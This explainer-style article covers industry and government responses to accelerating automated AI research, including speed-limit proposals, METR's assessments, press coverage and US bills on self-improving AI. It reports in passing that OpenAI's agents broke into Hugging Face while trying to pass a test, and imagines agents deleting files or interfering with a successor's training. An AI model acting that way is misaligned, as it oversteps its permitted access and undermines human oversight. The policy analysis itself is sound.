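perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If the probability rose to one in four, the perplexity would fall to 4, so a lower perplexity means a better model. Before crossing the first threshold, developers would have to show that they could monitor their models reliably.

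A company cannot easily make a model look weaker or stronger on perplexity by choosing a few favourable tasks. But perplexity depends on the text used for the test and on how a model divides text into tokens. Jakub Pachocki, who introduced the idea on 22 November, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A system could therefore become much better at research while its perplexity hardly changed. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because the company calculates them on its own internal code.

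The two companies disagree mainly about who should decide. OpenAI proposes an agreement among developers, while Amodei wants public authorities to have the power to block a model. OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says it wants common rules because its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and because it makes major safety decisions without knowing what standards its rivals follow.

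### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September call, according to The Indian Express, but Google went on to launch four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker. If he was right, Google has the same reasons for caution as Anthropic, but outsiders know much less about Google's pace than about Anthropic's.

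Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown and told companies to police themselves. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta had itself delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

Elon Musk, who leads xAI, responded to Amodei's first essay with "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about automated research, which takes place before any release. Meanwhile, xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development.

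Google and Meta have also allowed some outside examination. Along with Anthropic and OpenAI, they took part in a trial assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk from AI agents that companies use internally. METR does not list xAI among the participants.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

When an AI company warns that AI may soon build its own successors, it is also claiming that its products are extraordinarily powerful. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said Anthropic's June proposal was not "a genuine call to slow down". The computer scientist Mark Riedl accused the big companies of joining a "hype train". Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares days before making the proposal.

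| 2026 | Warnings and restraint | Business |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic calls for a way to slow down or pause | Has just filed confidentially for a share sale, and releases Claude Fable 5 |
| September | Amodei calls for slower progress (12th) | Releases Claude Opus 5.5 (22nd) |
| October | Discloses a delay to pretraining | Publishes its prospectus (26th) |
| November | Declares its threshold met (10th), and announces the 14-day wait (30th) | Releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9th), and sells shares to the public (19th) |

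This timing is awkward for Anthropic but is weak evidence of its motives, because the company was raising money or preparing to sell shares for much of the year and almost any warning would have come close to a financial event. Its model releases are more relevant. Anthropic launched a new model ten days after Amodei had called for slower progress, and two more in November before it put new frontier releases on hold. Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, said it had "called for pacing, not pausing".

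The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, although the company had just announced a delay to its next model. Investors may have been impressed by Amodei's essay, in which he also described replacing outside software with programs that Claude had helped to write. Mynavi News reports that shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell that day. The essay may have worked as an advertisement whether or not Amodei intended it as one, but one day's trading isn't enough to establish why the price moved.

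The August risk report is better evidence against the simplest version of the charge of hype. A company that wanted to exaggerate its speed is unlikely to have told the public "less than a factor of 2" when its private figures implied 1.97. Anthropic may have had another motive for the lower figure, since a higher one would have brought it closer to its own threshold. That would be a reason to suspect that its reports understate its speed.

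Unlike ordinary publicity, a prospectus exposes a company to lawsuits from investors if it misleads them. This discourages exaggeration but also encourages lawyers to list every conceivable risk, so the declaration that Anthropic had met its threshold may partly reflect legal caution.

Companies that give outsiders access risk public criticism, which advertising usually does not expose them to. Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR later published criticisms of two other risk reports. Anthropic could still choose what METR saw and what the public could read. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that embedded evaluators do not have the full employee-like access that companies promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

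The other version of the charge is that Anthropic wants rules that would help it against competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulation suited to companies with many lawyers would let established companies write the rules and shut others out. Amodei has also asked the American government for antitrust exemptions so that companies can agree on safety standards, though such agreements could restrict competition as well as reduce danger.

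Some of his other positions fit this explanation less well. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, exempting small start-ups. A company seeking protection would probably also want a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. But in passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei says states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability.

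A speed limit could still help Anthropic. The company already waits 14 days, and a legal requirement would make its American rivals wait too. But it would also lengthen Anthropic's own wait to at least 60 days, and a longer wait hurts a company more when its models contribute a lot to its research. Self-interest and safety are aligned here, because a company that wants to be careful has good reason to want its rivals to be careful too.

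Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would recognise this, a criticism that applies whatever Amodei's motives are. The postponed training run raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic will start it in January if it is satisfied with its progress on safety and security, and under the present voluntary arrangements the company itself decides whether that progress is enough.

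## How the public and governments have responded

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of major AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that they wanted governments to support an international effort to develop ways of managing increasingly automated AI development. That is a more modest request than the slowdown Dario Amodei called for in September under a similar title.

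### How the worry reached the public

The subject reached a much wider audience in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes his thread on X, in which he said AI could "kill us all in a decade". Days later, Amodei published his essay and the heads of rival companies agreed with him, so a dispute among specialists became a political story within about a week.

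The date in Coxon's warning changed as it spread. The Reuters explainer in TimesLIVE says he warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, or about 2030, but the words WLRN quotes suggest about 2036. The difference matters to a legislator deciding whether there is time to pass an ordinary bill.

News organisations also had to explain recursive self-improvement to readers new to it. *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune, points out that companies define the term differently. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the AP that researchers had used AI models to help build new ones for years, but that this had led to minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre thought companies were now much closer to such leaps and said that pursuing full autonomy was probably "the worst idea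 in the history of humanity".

Fortune put Aguirre's remark in its headline, which described him as a physics professor. He also runs the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The article mentions both jobs, but someone who read only the headline would have missed his long-standing position on the subject and Thickstun's calmer view.

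### What news reports lost from METR's findings

METR's November assessment of Anthropic was harder to report, because almost every finding came with a qualification. METR said it "did not see convincing evidence" of significant bottlenecks that would take effect within 12 months, and that it might be missing some. The AP wrote that researchers had found there were no bottlenecks holding back Anthropic's progress, which omitted the 12-month limit and the possibility that METR had missed some.

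ETV Bharat printed METR's own posts inside the AP story, so a careful reader could see how the two differed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* has the same story without the posts. The Indian Express used the heading "No bottlenecks", although the text below it was closer to what METR had said.

The estimate of speed also lost some of its meaning in news coverage. The AP first reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. It mentioned further down that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks, but it left out METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. KSL wrote in its summary that Anthropic is "accelerating AI development twice as fast as last year", which would literally mean that the acceleration, rather than the speed, had doubled.

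The AP quoted METR's complaint that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much progress was speeding up. The AP's most important omission was the conclusion of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. Without it, readers could easily have thought that METR considered the existing models dangerous.

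Even a short article could have avoided these losses. Infobae reported the range, the weakness of the staff polls, the redactions and the reasons the estimate might be too high or too low. Its one error was saying that staff thought they could work "up to" 12 times faster, when 12 was the average.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) includes another figure that the AP left out. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was 1.4 times instead of 1.9. This would have helped readers wondering about AI in general, since most headlines about Anthropic's doubling didn't indicate whether the whole industry was moving that fast.

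Some commentators went further than the news reports. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) that a "naive extrapolation" could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he listed ways it could be wrong. A doubling of the pace at a company where people still direct the research does not show when those people will become unnecessary.

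### What voters have said

There is clearer evidence that the public worries about AI than that it supports any particular rule. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from that month's midterm elections, in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. To Lau and colleagues, voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

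The result is weak evidence of voters' views on loss of control, because it combines AI with data centres. Voters could give the same answer because they were angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills, feared that AI would escape human control, or wanted more data centres. Lau and colleagues give neither the exact question nor the sample size, which makes the result harder to interpret.

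Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* says that multiple polls have found that guardrails on the AI industry are popular. "Guardrails" could mean anything from reporting accidents to banning a technology, and people who support accident reporting may oppose a ban. A poll about automated AI research would need to explain what it is, propose a specific limit and mention the drawbacks that limit might have. Politicians who cite general worry as support for a ban are claiming more than these polls can show.

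### The White House and China

President Donald Trump rejected the executives' calls to slow down. On 14 September he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". In another post that month, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

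On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed what the White House called an accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and these provisions concern how a company governs itself. An auditor could examine automated research, but a company could meet the reported terms while its AI systems took over more of its research.

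Trump told reporters the same day that the companies would be "policing each other", Common Dreams reports. They have some reason to, since one company's accident could bring regulation on all of them. But competitors see little of each other's internal research, where the problem would start.

The United States has also begun talking to China about AI. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. The channel could help after AI agents from one country break into systems in the other. It does not limit automated research, but any later agreement to do so would probably require this kind of contact first.

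### Bills that address automated research

Several proposals in Congress use the language of this debate, but only some would regulate AI research itself. The table gives the latest reported status of each.

| Proposal | Status | What it would do | Does it address automated research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Introduced by August | Have the government track and test AI's ability to do AI research | Yes, by measuring it |
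| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, under revision in November | Require audits and let the government suspend dangerous development | Yes, in the planned revision |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Announced in September | Ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist | Yes, directly |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Unveiled before the midterms | Ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI | Indirectly, through the pause |
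| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Make developers keep a way to shut systems down | No, though a shutdown could stop it |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced in September | Have the government develop ways to find and control AI agents | No, though researchers' agents could be covered |

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act addresses the problem most closely. According to MeriTalk, it would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI had completed without human review and how the company had calculated those estimates. The evaluators would also have to test a model's ability to do AI research directly before its release.

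Its weakness is that companies could refuse to take part. The office of the Republican Pat Harrigan, one of its sponsors, stressed that participation in NIST's evaluations would remain voluntary. Comparable figures from several companies would still be an improvement, because Anthropic now gives outsiders far more data on this than OpenAI or Google. However, testing before release would come late, because a company can use a model for its own research months before the public sees it.

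The original FRONTIER Act grants stronger powers. WLRN reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That condition might be hard to meet in time. If research is accelerating, the danger could look distant in one quarter and be hard to reverse by the next, and a court could reasonably doubt that the risk was imminent while every system still obeyed its operators.

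The Democrat Lori Trahan has been reworking the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that under her version developers would have to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. They use the term for AI that contributes to building new models while people do little of the work. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

The definition could determine whether such a law had any effect. If the law applied only where humans were barely involved, it might not cover the acceleration at Anthropic, where AI still mainly assists people. If it covered any use of AI in building AI, it would apply to almost every software company, including a start-up that used a chatbot to debug its code. Legislators could instead set a threshold based on the pace of progress, as Anthropic's policy does, but they would need companies' data to know when one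 had reached it.

Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Common Dreams describes the target as AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input. A company might therefore avoid the ban by having an employee approve each step, even if she understood very little of what she was approving.

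Khanna also wants independent auditors inside every leading developer, reporting directly to a new federal agency. This may be more useful than the ban, because auditors with a legal duty to report could show the government the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is the most sweeping. According to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence makes rules, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, which goes far beyond what the July letter requested.

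### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. This improves the prospects of some of these bills in the Congress that meets in January, but Trump could still veto them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

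House members from both parties have started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Besides helping to write bills, it plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, using members' contacts in industry and intelligence to find out what happened. That could shorten the time between an incident and a hearing, although the caucus would still depend on companies to notice and disclose incidents.

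Another dispute is about which committee should do the work. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls the threat from automated AI research time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively. But according to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions. These leaders have expertise worth keeping, but automated research involves commerce, science and national security at once, and several committees working separately would probably take longer to agree on a bill.

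### States and the European Union

States may act sooner than Congress. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, Boston 25 News reports. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. Both laws could expose problems at AI companies, but how much they reveal about automated research will depend on whether overseers examine how companies use models before releasing them.

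Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. States could then add requirements for automated research if Congress passed weak ones. Developers would also have several sets of rules to follow, and large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a risk that developers should manage, whether or not automated research is the cause. But a company could conclude that each model was controllable and still develop successive models too quickly for anyone to check them properly.

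### Whether it distracts from present harms

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) argued that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent problems. It acknowledged that misaligned superintelligence would be extremely dangerous and that governments would eventually have to deal with it. But it argued that such systems were still far off, partly on the basis of a survey published that March, in which 76% of 475 AI researchers said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

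Later evidence has weakened part of that case. Brookings said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. A year later, the shadow evaluations showed that agents had learned technicians' work before other parts of research.

The argument about priorities does not depend on that forecast and remains serious. Legislators have limited time, so any time they spend on a speculative danger is taken from other issues. When Amodei published his September essay, the House had one week left before a break that would last until after the midterms. In November, much of Congress's attention to AI went to Nvidia, after a scandal involving its chief executive and new questions about chip sales to China.

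How much a focus on loss of control takes attention away from present harms depends on the policy. Incident reporting would help with both an AI agent that deletes a hospital's files and one that interferes with its successor's training. Brookings itself supported research on misalignment in existing systems because it might also help with later ones. A ban on superintelligence would do much less for people AI already harms, so the objection is stronger against that proposal.

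### Whether it is panic

The journalist Eoin Higgins made a blunter objection on 2 December. *Hyster-AI* (Higgins, 2026) argues that fears of all-powerful AI that starts "thinking for itself" have no basis in reality, though it concedes that recursive self-improvement is concerning on the face of it. Higgins is right that nobody has observed an all-powerful system, but the argument about automated research does not require a system that thinks for itself in any deep sense. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test.

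Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on international development, gives a better response to this kind of doubt in the South African Mail & Guardian. He grants that current models are unreliable and far from omnipotent, and that forecasts of recursive self-improvement are disputed. He compares loss of control to the unlikely catastrophes that insurers and financial regulators already prepare for. The comparison supports some preparation but doesn't establish how much, because insurers can usually estimate the chance of a disaster, and nobody can yet do that for loss of control.

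### Whether rules would help the wrong people

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has suggested that the leading companies may be pursuing "regulatory capture", or rules whose costs would burden smaller competitors. This is hard to reconcile with Trump's argument that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies requesting it. A given rule could have either effect, so the dispute needs to be about specific rules.

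The FRONTIER Act would adjust its audits to a company's revenue and resources, which answers part of Sacks' objection. A small company could still suffer if it grew into the full requirements before it could comfortably pay for them. Licensing by a new department, as in the Sanders–Casar plan, is more likely to protect incumbents, because a company with an approved model could sell it while a newcomer waited for permission.

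Other critics are more worried about giving power to officials. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people developing the technology to know its details, according to Common Dreams. The same is true of most technical industries, and legislatures usually respond by hiring experts. The Monitoring Act would start to build such expertise in government. It would not give officials the power to stop anything, but they would already have seen a company's figures if they later had to decide whether to suspend its research.

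### Whether it concedes ground to China

The Trump administration's main reason for refusing to slow down is that a pause would give China a chance to catch up. The Reuters explainer says companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that everyone slow down but fears slowing down alone. Countries face the same problem, which is harder to solve because they cannot easily inspect each other's laboratories.

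This is a strong objection to a long pause by the United States alone, but a weak one to monitoring or incident reporting, which would take up some of developers' staff time without necessarily delaying a model. It also assumes that whoever builds the most advanced system will control it. Being first would not help a country if automated research produced a system that nobody could control.

The administration has also been less consistent about China than this argument implies. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments. Members of both parties now want to tighten export controls through the annual defence bill. Tighter controls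 could slow Chinese developers, so that American ones would risk less by waiting, but might also make China less willing to agree to a shared limit.
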